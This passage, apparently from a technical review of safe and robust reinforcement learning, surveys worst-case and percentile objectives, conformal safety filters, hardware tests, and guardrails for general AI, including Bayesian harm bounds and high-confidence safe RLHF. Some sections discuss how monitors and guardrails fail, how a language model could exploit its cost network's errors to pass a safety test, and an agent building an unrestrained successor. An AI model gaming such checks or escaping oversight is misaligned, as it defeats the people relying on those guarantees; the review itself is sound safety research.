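| Slow | 6, 6, 6 | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4 |

The percentile objective, due to Delage and Mannor, looks for the highest return that a policy reaches in all but a fraction $\delta$ of the models, weighted by the posterior:

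$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{P}\big[J(\pi,P)\ge y\big]\ge1-\delta$$

With $\delta=0.05$ it picks the medium route, which earns at least 7 with probability 0.97. This guarantee doesn't limit losses in the remaining models, so the figure would still be 7 if the route earned −1,000 on very slippery ground. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) applies the same idea to the probability of meeting a formal requirement, and notes that accepting less risk of a bad model may lower the probability the policy can guarantee.

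Optimising a percentile is NP-hard in general. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes an exception where the transitions are known and the uncertainty about rewards is Gaussian. The return of each policy is then Gaussian too, and its 5th percentile is the mean minus 1.645 standard deviations.

Xu and Mannor studied the trade-off between nominal and worst-case return, which a designer can settle by giving each a weight. The weighted score is not a lower bound, since the medium route scores 6.4 in the table but earns only 4 on very slippery ground. The weights also make explicit how much the designer cares about the worst case. For the worn machine with errors of up to 0.09, the cautious policy scores higher only if the worst case gets more than 65% of the weight.

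*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines conditional value at risk over models as the average return over the worst few per cent of models. For the fast route, the worst 5% is made up of 3% with a return of 0 and 2% with a return of 5, so the average is 2. Unlike a percentile, this average falls whenever the worst models get worse, but an individual model's return can still be below it. It also doesn't account for bad luck within each model. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the measure to both model uncertainty and chance within a model.

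Percentiles and conditional value at risk are only as accurate as the posterior they are computed from. If the true probability of very slippery ground is 0.06, with the difference taken from firm ground, the medium route's 5th percentile is 4 instead of 7.

### Better-shaped sets

A designer can also keep optimising for the worst case but choose a better set of possible models. Petrik and Russell (2019) argue in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that building these sets as confidence regions makes planners too cautious. They use Bayesian inference to choose the size and position of a set that gives the same guarantee.

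In *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) change the shape of the uncertainty set. They prove that the guarantee falls short of the best percentile by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the set's largest span. The span is how much the expected value after an action can vary within the set. The set should therefore be narrow in directions that affect the return and can be wide in others.

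In their example, an action has three possible outcomes, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1. Moving probability between the first two changes nothing, so the set only has to be narrow for the third. At 80% confidence, an ordinary set guarantees a return of −0.06 and the reshaped one 0.16. (The exact percentile is about 0.153, so 0.16 is slightly too high, but the improvement is real.)

Across five test problems, reshaping reduced the gap between the guaranteed return and the nominal optimum by a factor of 2.8 on average. The gap fell from 77% of the nominal return to 12% for a cart balancing a pole, but it fell only from 97% to 90% for a shop's inventory. Without a prior, the average factor was 1.6, and the designer must then choose the shape on separate data for the theory to apply. Part of the reduction comes from tighter bounds rather than better policies, so these figures overstate the improvement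 in the agent's actual return.

### Minimising regret

Worst-case return can be dominated by a model in which every policy does badly. Robust regret avoids this by comparing a policy with the best one for each model:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big[\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',P)-J(\pi,P)\Big]$$

In the table, the medium route's return is never more than 2 below the best route's. But low regret doesn't guarantee a high return, since a policy can have zero regret in a model where every policy fails.

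Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prepare a portfolio of policies in advance and let the agent choose among them as it learns which model applies. In their example, an actuator slips by an unknown amount $p$ between 0 and 1. With calibration $c$, a multiple of 1/8, the actuator succeeds with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. A single calibration of 1/2 has a worst-case regret of 1/4. Three calibrations (0, 1/2 and 1) reduce this to 1/16, and five evenly spaced ones to 1/64. These figures assume that the agent always uses the best calibration in the portfolio, so they leave out any return lost while finding it.

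Regret is harder to compute than worst-case return. Even for two fixed policies and a rectangular set, the model that maximises the difference in their returns may not be an extreme point of the set. In another example from the paper, a transition probability $x$ can be anything from 0 to 1, and the difference is $x(1-x)/(4-x)$. This is zero at both ends and largest at $x=4-2\sqrt3\approx0.54$.

Engelen and colleagues prove that with a rectangular uncertainty set, it is coNP-hard to check whether a policy's regret is below a given number, and both NP-hard and coNP-hard to find the best policy. They also remove a restriction on the policies from the 2016 proof that comparing a policy with a baseline is hard. Checking a given portfolio of policies is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers, even when the set is rectangular and no state can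 recur. Their practical method divides the uncertainty set into cells, finds a policy for each and groups policies with similar regrets.

### Offline learning without a penalty

The case for pessimism in offline learning is strongest when data are thin, because its guarantee requires the data to cover well only the path of one good policy. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (December 2025) introduces NEUBAY, which drops pessimism and maximises the average return over 100 learned models. Each simulated run uses one of these models throughout. The agent remembers the run so far, so it can learn to recognise which model it is in and adapt.

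Without a penalty, errors in the learned value function tend to inflate the agent's estimates. NEUBAY counters this with long simulated runs. For a run of $H$ steps, the training target is the sum of the discounted simulated rewards plus $\gamma^H$ times the estimated value of the last state. With $\gamma=0.99$, that estimate has a weight of 0.95 after 5 steps, 0.37 after 100 and 0.007 after 500. Some caution remains, because a run stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the data. A stricter cutoff shortened the runs and lowered the average score on twelve D4RL datasets from 80.1 to 22.5.

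The paper also tests what happens when a penalty is put back. The table gives average scores.

| Penalty weight | D4RL walking and running | NeoRL walking and running | Robot hand | Ant in a maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

This comparison is biased towards using no penalty, because the other settings had been tuned for a penalty weight of zero. The averages also obscure large gains on individual datasets. With a suitable weight, the score on one hopping-robot dataset rose from 54.2 to 105.8.

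NEUBAY scored 80.1 on the D4RL walking and running tasks, compared with 83.6 for the best conservative methods, and 64.7 on NeoRL, compared with 73.3. The quality and coverage of the data explain much of the variation in its results. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage. There is more to gain from untried actions when the data come from poor policies, but the models have little basis for predicting what those actions do when coverage is narrow.

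These scores measure return, and the tests had no safety budget. An agent that adapts after deployment has to try uncertain actions, which may do little harm with a lever but a lot with a bridge. The paper suggests restoring the penalty where safety matters. Two of the method's settings were tuned for each dataset using returns in the true environment. This is common on these benchmarks, but a designer with only recordings can't do it.

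### Adjusting the caution to the data

A fixed penalty can be too strong where data are plentiful and too weak where they are scarce. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) varies the penalty from state to state. It builds on implicit Q-learning, which values a state by a level near the top of the range of action values in the data. UNIQ lowers this level where several value networks disagree. To make the disagreement comparable between tasks, it divides the disagreement by a high quantile of the prediction errors on held-out data. This sets one scale for the whole task and gives no guarantee for any particular state.

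On nine D4RL datasets, UNIQ averaged 85.2, compared with 81.6 for implicit Q-learning. The gains were largest where coverage was uneven. For example, UNIQ gained 7.2 points on data from a walking robot's whole training history, while gains were as small as 0.1 points for a running robot. EDAC, which trains a large collection of value networks, averaged 92.9, but Upadhyay estimates that it needed about ten times as much memory.

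The main comparison uses UNIQ's best scores and published results for the other methods, so UNIQ's advantage over implicit Q-learning may be smaller than it looks. On one hopping-robot dataset, UNIQ scores 101.6 in the main table but 59.3 in a separate test with a single random seed. UNIQ also has a second penalty whose weight is the same in every state, and the best weight varies between datasets. A weight of 1 gave 77.4 on a walking-robot dataset but only 13.7 on the hopping-robot dataset, where removing the penalty gave 58.1.

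## When do the guarantees fail in practice?

A bound on return or cost is guaranteed only if its assumptions hold. If the bound has 95% confidence, the remaining 5% accounts for unlucky samples, but not for the chance that an assumption is false.

### Five assumptions

The guarantees depend on the true model being in the uncertainty set. If a robot falls twice in 1,000 crossings of a dry bridge, the exact binomial upper bound on its fall probability is about 0.6%, but on a wet bridge the true probability might be 5%. More dry crossings would tighten the bound without accounting for the higher risk on a wet bridge.

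The guarantees can fail when the state leaves out something that affects risk. Suppose the robot can't sense rain, half of its test crossings took place in rain, and it falls on 10% of wet crossings and no dry ones. Its measured risk is 5% per crossing, but a policy that earns more by delivering mostly in rain has a risk close to 10%. Models that compress camera images into a short code, called a latent, can lose such information. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that a safe and an unsafe state can share one latent, so a safety filter has to treat them alike. If the designer calibrates the filter to accept few failures, it also rejects the safe state.

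The guarantees can fail if the dynamics change after the designer collects the data, for example as grippers wear out or batteries age. Discarding old data helps, but if only the latest 1% of samples still apply, the radius of an uncertainty set built from the Weissman bound grows tenfold. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) presents an alternative that keeps adapting a robot's policy to the current dynamics under safety constraints. This reduces the risk but does not bound it.

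A bound on cost limits harm only if the cost measures that harm. A designer might require a walking humanoid to keep its hips above a certain height, as a stand-in for not falling. A robot that walks upright into a person then incurs no cost, and the bound on its cost is still correct.

Finally, a guarantee can fail when the optimiser solves a different problem from the one the theorem describes. *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner, 2021) bounds the cost of a policy update using the largest model error at any state and action. Nobody can compute that maximum in a large problem, so the algorithm constrains the average disagreement between learned models instead. This average can be small even if the model is badly wrong in a few dangerous states. In simulation, the method needed 10 to 20 times less data than model-free methods,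 but it kept to the safety limits slightly less well during training.

### Does disagreement track the real error?

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested how well ensemble disagreement serves as a proxy for model error on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks predicted the latent of the next camera image. A separate network converted the predicted latents into block positions so that the researchers could compare disagreement with the physical error.

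Under familiar conditions, disagreement was a fair guide to the error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56. Over simulated runs of 15 steps, the length at which a planner might use disagreement, the correlation fell to 0.22.

When the researchers made the floor slippery, the physical error rose to 2.79 times its normal value, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. A change in lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%.

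The networks received three successive images but made almost no use of the block's motion between them. Removing all motion from the earlier images changed the prediction error by a few per cent at most. All the training data had the same friction, so learning to infer it wouldn't have improved the networks' predictions during training. Khan and Šiljak conclude that adding more varied networks wouldn't help, because networks that ignore the evidence of a change won't disagree when one occurs. Their ensemble was small and lightly trained, and they studied a single task, but a fully trained public model also ignored the motion.

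How closely disagreement tracks prediction error also depends on which behaviour produced the test data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports that the correlation between disagreement and the error in predicted image features was 0.678 on data from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (indistinguishable from zero) on data from random behaviour.

Optimisation makes these gaps more dangerous. Suppose a model is badly wrong at 100 of 10,000 state-action pairs, and disagreement reveals 95 of them. A pair chosen at random has a 0.0005 probability of being one of the five undetected errors. But a planner that maximises penalised return will steer towards any of those five where the model overestimates the reward.

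To measure the effect, *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) took the states and actions that policies had reached inside a learned model, loaded them into the true simulator and compared the simulator's next states with the model's. For a simulated running robot, uncertainty penalties tracked the true error much less closely on these data than in the paper's other test, whose data did not come from the optimisation.

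### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction turns an uncalibrated error score into a threshold with a stated coverage. The designer records the model's prediction error in $n$ calibration runs and takes the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$-th smallest as the threshold $q$. With 100 runs and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 96th smallest. The error $e$ in a new run then satisfies

$$\Pr[e\le q]\ge 1-\alpha$$

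The errors need not follow any particular distribution, but the new run has to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, which means that every ordering of the runs is equally likely. A new policy can break this condition. For example, if the error exceeds $q$ exactly when a run crosses a wet floor, and 5% of the calibration runs crossed one, the coverage is 95%. It drops to 50% if the optimised policy takes a wet short cut in half of its runs.

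Guarantees also depend on which quantity the designer calibrates. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) calibrates a threshold on ensemble disagreement. Its filter, UNISafe, treats any prediction with disagreement above the threshold as a possible failure and switches to a fallback policy. The guarantee limits how often UNISafe flags familiar situations, but not how often it misses dangerous ones. In a simulated task of pulling a block out of a stack, the failure rate was 20% with UNISafe and 30% with an otherwise similar filter.

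Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use the error that the robot observes instead. Their filter compares each predicted latent with the one inferred from the next camera image. It then considers every latent within a radius $q_t$ of the next prediction and judges the proposed action by the least safe. Adaptive conformal inference sets the radius. After each step, it updates a working error level by

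$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{miss}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{miss}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers $\alpha_t$, which enlarges the next radius. Over $T$ steps, the share of misses differs from $\alpha$ by at most $(\max\{\alpha,1-\alpha\}+\lambda)/(\lambda T)$, whatever process generates the errors.

This result doesn't need exchangeability, but it only limits the average miss rate over time, so all the misses could fall in the few steps before a collision. The radius can also grow so large that it includes impossible states, so Cao and Bansal cap it using calibration runs, which makes exchangeability necessary again. They note that the filter can violate this assumption if the calibration runs contain no recovery manoeuvres. With the settings from their robot experiment, the theorem's upper bound on misses is 45% of steps even in a very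 long run, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%.

Observed prediction errors can reveal changes that an ensemble misses. When a simulated car entered a zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training, UNISafe's disagreement score barely changed, and the car crashed under its control. The prediction error rose sharply, and the adaptive filter, which uses that error, steered the car away. But the error appears only after the model has made a mistake, which may be too late if the first mistake is fatal.

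### An average cost and a disaster

An expected cost of 0.1 per episode can mean minor damage of 0.1 in every episode, or a disaster with a cost of 1 in 10% of episodes. A per-episode limit addresses the second case by requiring the probability of any unsafe step in an episode to be at most $\delta$.

Mestres and colleagues extend their method to limits of this kind. In their robot experiments, however, the direct version tended to stall learning, perhaps because it gives only one signal per episode. They replaced it with a cost at every step. In an episode of $N$ steps, the cost is $1-\delta/N$ for an unsafe step and $-\delta/N$ for a safe one, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the failure probability to at most $\delta$.

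Discounting raises the guaranteed limit from $\delta$ to

$$\delta\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^N}{N(1-\gamma)\gamma^{N-1}}$$

The experiments used $\gamma=0.99$. For the humanoid, with 500 steps per episode and $\delta=0.1$, the limit is about 3. For the drone, with 1,000 steps and $\delta=0.05$, it is about 115. These limits guarantee nothing, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Tightening the constraint restores the guarantee but shrinks the humanoid's allowance per step by a factor of 30.

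### Tests on physical machines

Mestres and colleagues trained their policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. The humanoid had to keep its hips at least 0.4 metres high while squatting, and its hips and head no higher than 0.2 metres while crawling. The drone had to stay at least 0.1 metres from obstacles, some of which flew towards it.

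In simulation, the method broke the limits much less often than standard training without a constraint. A penalty for unsafe behaviour worked about as well on the squatting task, but only with a well-chosen weight. On hardware, the drone avoided the obstacles and stayed within its arena. The experiments section gives no count of hardware runs or violations, so the hardware tests show that the policies can work on real machines but not how often they fail.

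The theory behind the training method also requires far more data than the experiments used. The squatting policy has more than 160,000 weights. If no entry of the estimated gradient exceeds 1 and the required accuracy is 0.1, the theorem requires about 800 million simulated episodes per update for 95% confidence over all of training. The experiment ran 4,096 simulations in parallel. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't meet the theorem's data requirement and that the robots were safer than the guarantees imply.

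*SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) gives clearer evidence from hardware. Domain randomisation, a common way to prepare a policy for reality, trains the policy in many simulators with different physical parameters and limits its average cost across them. SPiDR adds a penalty to the cost wherever the simulators disagree about the next state. Its theorem guarantees that the real expected cost stays within the budget if the penalty covers the largest mismatch between any simulator and reality. No one can measure that mismatch without real data, and simulators that all omit the same motor delay can agree on a wrong prediction.

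SPiDR kept within its cost limits on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1 robot. Plain domain randomisation met the limits in simulation but far exceeded them in reality. The car also earned more reward with SPiDR, because it drove more slowly and overshot the target less often. With SPiDR, the Go1 completed every trial without falling, whereas a competing robust method succeeded in only 12% of trials. However, each Go1 policy had only ten trials, so the 95% upper bound on the fall probability of a policy that never fell is still 26%.

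Cao and Bansal ran the largest of these tests, with 480 runs on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 60 failed and 60 successful recordings with each of four filters. A third of the recordings were ordinary, a third included a sudden jerk, and a third were run with camera images reaching the model ten steps late. With late images, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as theirs. But the replayed commands don't respond to what the filter does, so the test doesn't cover how a filter and a live policy influence each other.

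| Test | Runs | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mestres and colleagues: humanoid and drone | not stated | none at the settings used | tasks carried out, obstacles avoided |
| As and colleagues: race car | 5 per policy | average cost, if the penalty covers the mismatch | within the limit |
| As and colleagues: four-legged robot | 10 per policy | same as for the car | within the limit, no falls |
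| Cao and Bansal: arm with dustpan | 480 over four filters | share of steps with errors outside the radius | most failures prevented when images were late |
| Seo and colleagues: arm playing Jenga | 50 replayed failures | rate of false alarms | fewer collapses than without the uncertainty check |

In all of these tests, the robots performed better than the theorems could guarantee. But the samples are too small to establish a low failure rate, and so are those in the exploration studies by Vignola et al. and Wendl et al., which had three and five race-car runs.

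### Attacks on observations

A guarantee based on an uncertainty set of transition models depends on the policy seeing the true state. If an attacker shifts a robot's position reading by one metre, the robot may steer off a bridge even though its transition model is correct. Enlarging the set doesn't solve this by itself, because the damage depends on which wrong action the robot takes, and this differs between policies.

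Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, therefore take the worst case over observations. Let $\Omega(s,\pi)$ be the set of actions that policy $\pi$ might take in state $s$ when the attacker can report any state within a distance $\epsilon$ of it. The worst-case cost of taking action $a$ is

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s',\pi)}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

The transition probabilities stay fixed, and the attacker influences only the action. (The printed training target has a minimum where it should have a maximum, so it would estimate the best case.) TCRL also trains against attacks that build up from one step to the next, and tries to make rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

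In one of four simulated tasks, a ball has to run between two boundaries. Under the strongest of these attacks, the average cost in this task rose from 4.6 to 241.5 for a policy with ordinary constrained training, and from 0 to 1.6 for TCRL. Under a simpler attack that aims only to raise the cost, a method trained on that attack had lower costs than TCRL in all four tasks. The strongest attack was also meant to reduce rewards, but in all four tasks TCRL earned more under it than without any attack. A stronger attack is therefore probably possible, and it might cause much higher costs.

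## Can the same pessimism make more general AI systems safer?

The methods described so far rely on the designer to describe the environment's states and to say which outcomes are harmful. An AI system that writes software or gives advice works in a world that nobody can describe in these terms, and it may fail in ways nobody has thought of. A few proposals extend worst-case or high-confidence bounds to such systems. The most ambitious are theoretical, and the one researchers have tested on language models guarantees much less.

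### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent whose world models may depend on the entire history, so the environment need not be an MDP. Mistakes may also be permanent. The agent assigns prior probabilities to a countable list of models and updates them by Bayes' rule. At each step, it selects models from most to least probable until their total posterior probability exceeds $\beta$, then plans for the highest worst-case return over this set. If four models have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, an agent with $\beta=0.9$ considers the first two, and an agent with $\beta=0.98$ considers the first three.

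Such an agent avoids whatever it doesn't understand, so it would learn little by itself. It can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. To decide whether to do so, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and uses them to calculate the return the mentor would get. If that return exceeds the agent's own worst-case return by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses whenever the agent's worst-case return is zero.

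Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's lists contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and that real rewards always exceed some positive minimum. They prove that, with probability 1, the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of asking for help tends to zero. The theorems put no limit on how long this takes. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.5, the agent ends up taking the larger reward more than half the time.

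### Avoiding unprecedented events

The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that a program can detect within limits on time and memory, which depend on the class of models. Let $w(P^*)$ be the prior probability of the true model. With probability at least

$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(P^*)}$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. If $E$ ever happens, the mentor chose the action that first brought it about.

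To prove this, Cohen and Hutter alter the true model so that all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened. The constant $c_E$ is the altered model's prior probability divided by the true model's. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions, so data can't change this ratio. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the altered model stays in the agent's set, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case return of zero. The agent then picks another action or, if every action has a worst case of zero, calls the mentor. The remaining risk is that misleading data make the true model look very improbable. The chance that its probability ever falls to $1/k$ of its prior value is at most $1/k$.

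Nobody has to define or foresee a catastrophe, but the required pessimism is extreme. If the true model has a prior probability of 0.01 and the altered model is a thousand times less probable, 95% protection requires $\beta=0.9999995$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true model gains probability before the agent takes over. They give no practical algorithm, because computing the posterior over such a broad class of models is intractable.

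The theorem also allows $E$ to happen while the mentor is in charge. This is a weakness if the agent calls for help too late, for example when a car is already going too fast to stop. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note that each mentor inherits the consequences of earlier actions, and that whether mentors can always avoid bad events needs study.

Their own agent is cautious without planning for the worst model. It maximises ordinary expected return, but its prior allows for rewards as low as $-L$, although real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose by trying something new. A mentor takes over when the expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random, less and less often. The agent nearly matches the best mentor at all but roughly $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps, whereas the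 2020 theorems give no rate.

The agent's own policy is never the first to cause $E$ if $L\ge2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that detects $E$, and $C$ is a constant. Each extra bit doubles the required $L$, which also raises the limit on how often the agent may need rescuing. The expected number of steps at which the value is −1 or below is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w(P^*)}$$

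This is about 7 billion for an event that takes only 20 bits to describe, with $C=0$, $\gamma=0.99$ and a prior probability of $2^{-100}$. The agent is also not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen warn that it might build a successor without the same restraint, and that the mentor might be unable to stop it.

### A cautious but plausible theory

Like a shield, a guardrail only blocks dangerous actions that another system proposes. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, ask how a guardrail can bound the probability of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. Averaging the theories' predictions can fail, because the true theory may be in the minority. Trusting the most alarming theory would be safe, but some theory will object to almost anything. Their first rule therefore picks the theory with the highest product of posterior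 probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose three theories judge the same action:

| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average prediction is 0.051, so a guardrail that used the average and had a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. The cautious rule picks theory B and blocks the action.

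If the observations are independent draws from one distribution and the true theory has a positive prior probability, then after enough data the rule picks a theory that predicts at least as much harm as the true one. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. As data accumulate, the true theory gains nearly all the probability, and for an action with a fixed positive risk the bound eventually becomes exact. But if an action has no risk, the true theory's product of probability and predicted harm is zero. Any other theory that predicts harm has a higher product, however improbable it has become, so the rule can block the safe action forever.

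An agent's data are rarely independent, since its choices affect what it sees. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability. They keep each theory whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that theory and all theories ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm that any of the kept theories predicts. In the example, the bound is 0.01 with $\alpha=0.1$, 0.30 with $\alpha=0.05$ and 0.90 with $\alpha=0.01$. If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory, the bound holds for all actions at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

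This second rule drops a theory once the data make it improbable enough. But theories that make the same predictions about everything observed so far keep their relative probabilities. If one of them predicts that an untried action is dangerous, the action can stay blocked no matter how much other data the agent collects.

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated choice among ten actions. Each action's average reward depended on ten hidden binary digits, which gave 1,024 possible theories. An episode ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold, so seeking high rewards made explosions more likely. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare but rewards were low. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction.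 For 95% confidence, the theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, which is low enough that the guardrail blocks almost every action.

As with repeated bridge crossings, the risks can add up. With a limit of 0.1 on each action, even a guardrail that used the true probabilities could allow a 93% risk of an explosion over 25 actions.

### Safety limits for language models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, and a separate network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The language model then learns to write answers with high scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, which is the cost. Each answer counts as a single action, so there are no uncertain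 transitions, and the uncertainty lies in the learned cost.

During training, the model must satisfy a pessimistic limit on the average cost:

$$\bar C+K s\le d$$

Here $\bar C$ is the average cost of a batch of answers, $s$ is their standard deviation and $d$ is the budget. With batches of 64 answers, 4,000 held-out prompts and 90% confidence, the formula for $K$ gives about 0.69. After training, the model answers the held-out prompts. As in the earlier procedure for replacing a policy in use, the algorithm returns the model only if an upper confidence bound on its cost is within the budget. Here this final test requires a margin of only 0.02 standard deviations, so the stricter limit in training makes a pass likely. (The printed test compares the bound with zero. If the budget is not zero, an implementation has to subtract it first.)

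The theorem guarantees that the algorithm has at most a $\delta$ probability of returning a model whose average cost is over budget. It assumes that the average cost on the test prompts is normally distributed, which is a reasonable approximation for large samples. It also assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which may not hold if people search for prompts that get around the training.

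To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, 30 times on resampled sets of 1,000 prompts, with a budget of 0 and $\delta=0.1$. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the budget on a large separate dataset. If the trials were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be 9.5%, just below the permitted 10%. Since no model failed the test, the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

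They also compared the method with Safe RLHF, which limits the estimated average cost without a margin. Using Llama3.2-3B and 72,000 training samples, they trained one model with each method for each of five cost budgets. Both methods met budgets of 0, −4 and −7, but only the new method met −9 and −12. On 100 new prompts, GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It judged them less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

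Because the budget applies to the average, very harmless answers can offset harmful ones. Across the three models tested, which also included Qwen2.5-3B, the cost network still classed about 1% to 3% of answers as harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a successor by Chittepu and coauthors that constrains the distribution of costs instead of only its average.

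A more serious weakness is that the guarantee assumes that the learned cost matches the true harm. The final test uses new prompts but the same cost network, so a model that has learned to exploit the network's errors can pass. The zero point of the cost scale is also arbitrary, because the network learns only from differences in cost between answers. Adding 5 to every cost would leave its training loss unchanged but could put a model over budget. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless ones below, but Chittepu and colleagues leave these terms out.

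The guarantee also covers only models that the algorithm returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that such an algorithm can't regulate a model someone else has already trained.

Another proposal changes the usual penalty for moving away from a base model that imitates people. An ordinary Bayesian imitator can't quite rule out strange actions, and the optimiser can exploit this. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) replaces that imitator with a pessimistic one that asks for help when it is unsure what the person would do. In theory, this restrains the model at least as strongly as a penalty for moving away from the person's actual policy, but this imitator is intractable too.

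### If the true model is missing

The two Bayesian guarantees fail if the true model has a prior probability of zero. Cohen and Hutter avoid this by including every computable model, but that makes the calculation intractable. Bengio and colleagues point out that, with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The bound on harm can still fail, because a theory can predict ordinary events very well and be wrong about rare disasters. Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the data.

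Another option is to use deliberately incomplete models. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, known as a credal set, and the learner aims for the worst-case value of the true hypothesis. A hypothesis can then describe the part of the world that is understood and leave the rest open. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) uses a related representation for planning. This weakens the assumption that the hypotheses include the truth, but the truth must still lie in one of the sets.

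### If every action looks dangerous

A mentor gives a pessimistic agent an alternative to doing nothing. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that asking a mentor can work even with infinitely many states and irreversible mistakes, if the agent can transfer what it learns between similar states. Both the agent's regret and the number of questions it asks the mentor grow more slowly than the number of steps. But a mentor can't demonstrate what nobody has done, and Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent blocks unprecedented events whether they are good or bad, including any result that would take superhuman ability.

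A guardrail can also block less if it averages over theories instead of assuming the worst case. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes Scientist AI, a Bayesian predictor without goals of its own that could screen the actions of other systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the theory. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by a set amount, relative to giving no answer. A rise in the probability of harm from 1% to 2%, for example, raises the log-odds by 0.70. But because the prediction is an average, it can again understate the harm when the true theory has little weight, which is the problem that the 2024 bounds were meant to solve.

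The 2026 paper also considers whether the predictor might systematically understate harm. It bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor by the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training loss, and the second is the most that training can multiply this share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the first is small because causing the harm would take a rare, coordinated pattern of errors, and that the second is small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers, but they measure neither number. The guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that can't be inferred from the available data.

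### If nobody can define harm

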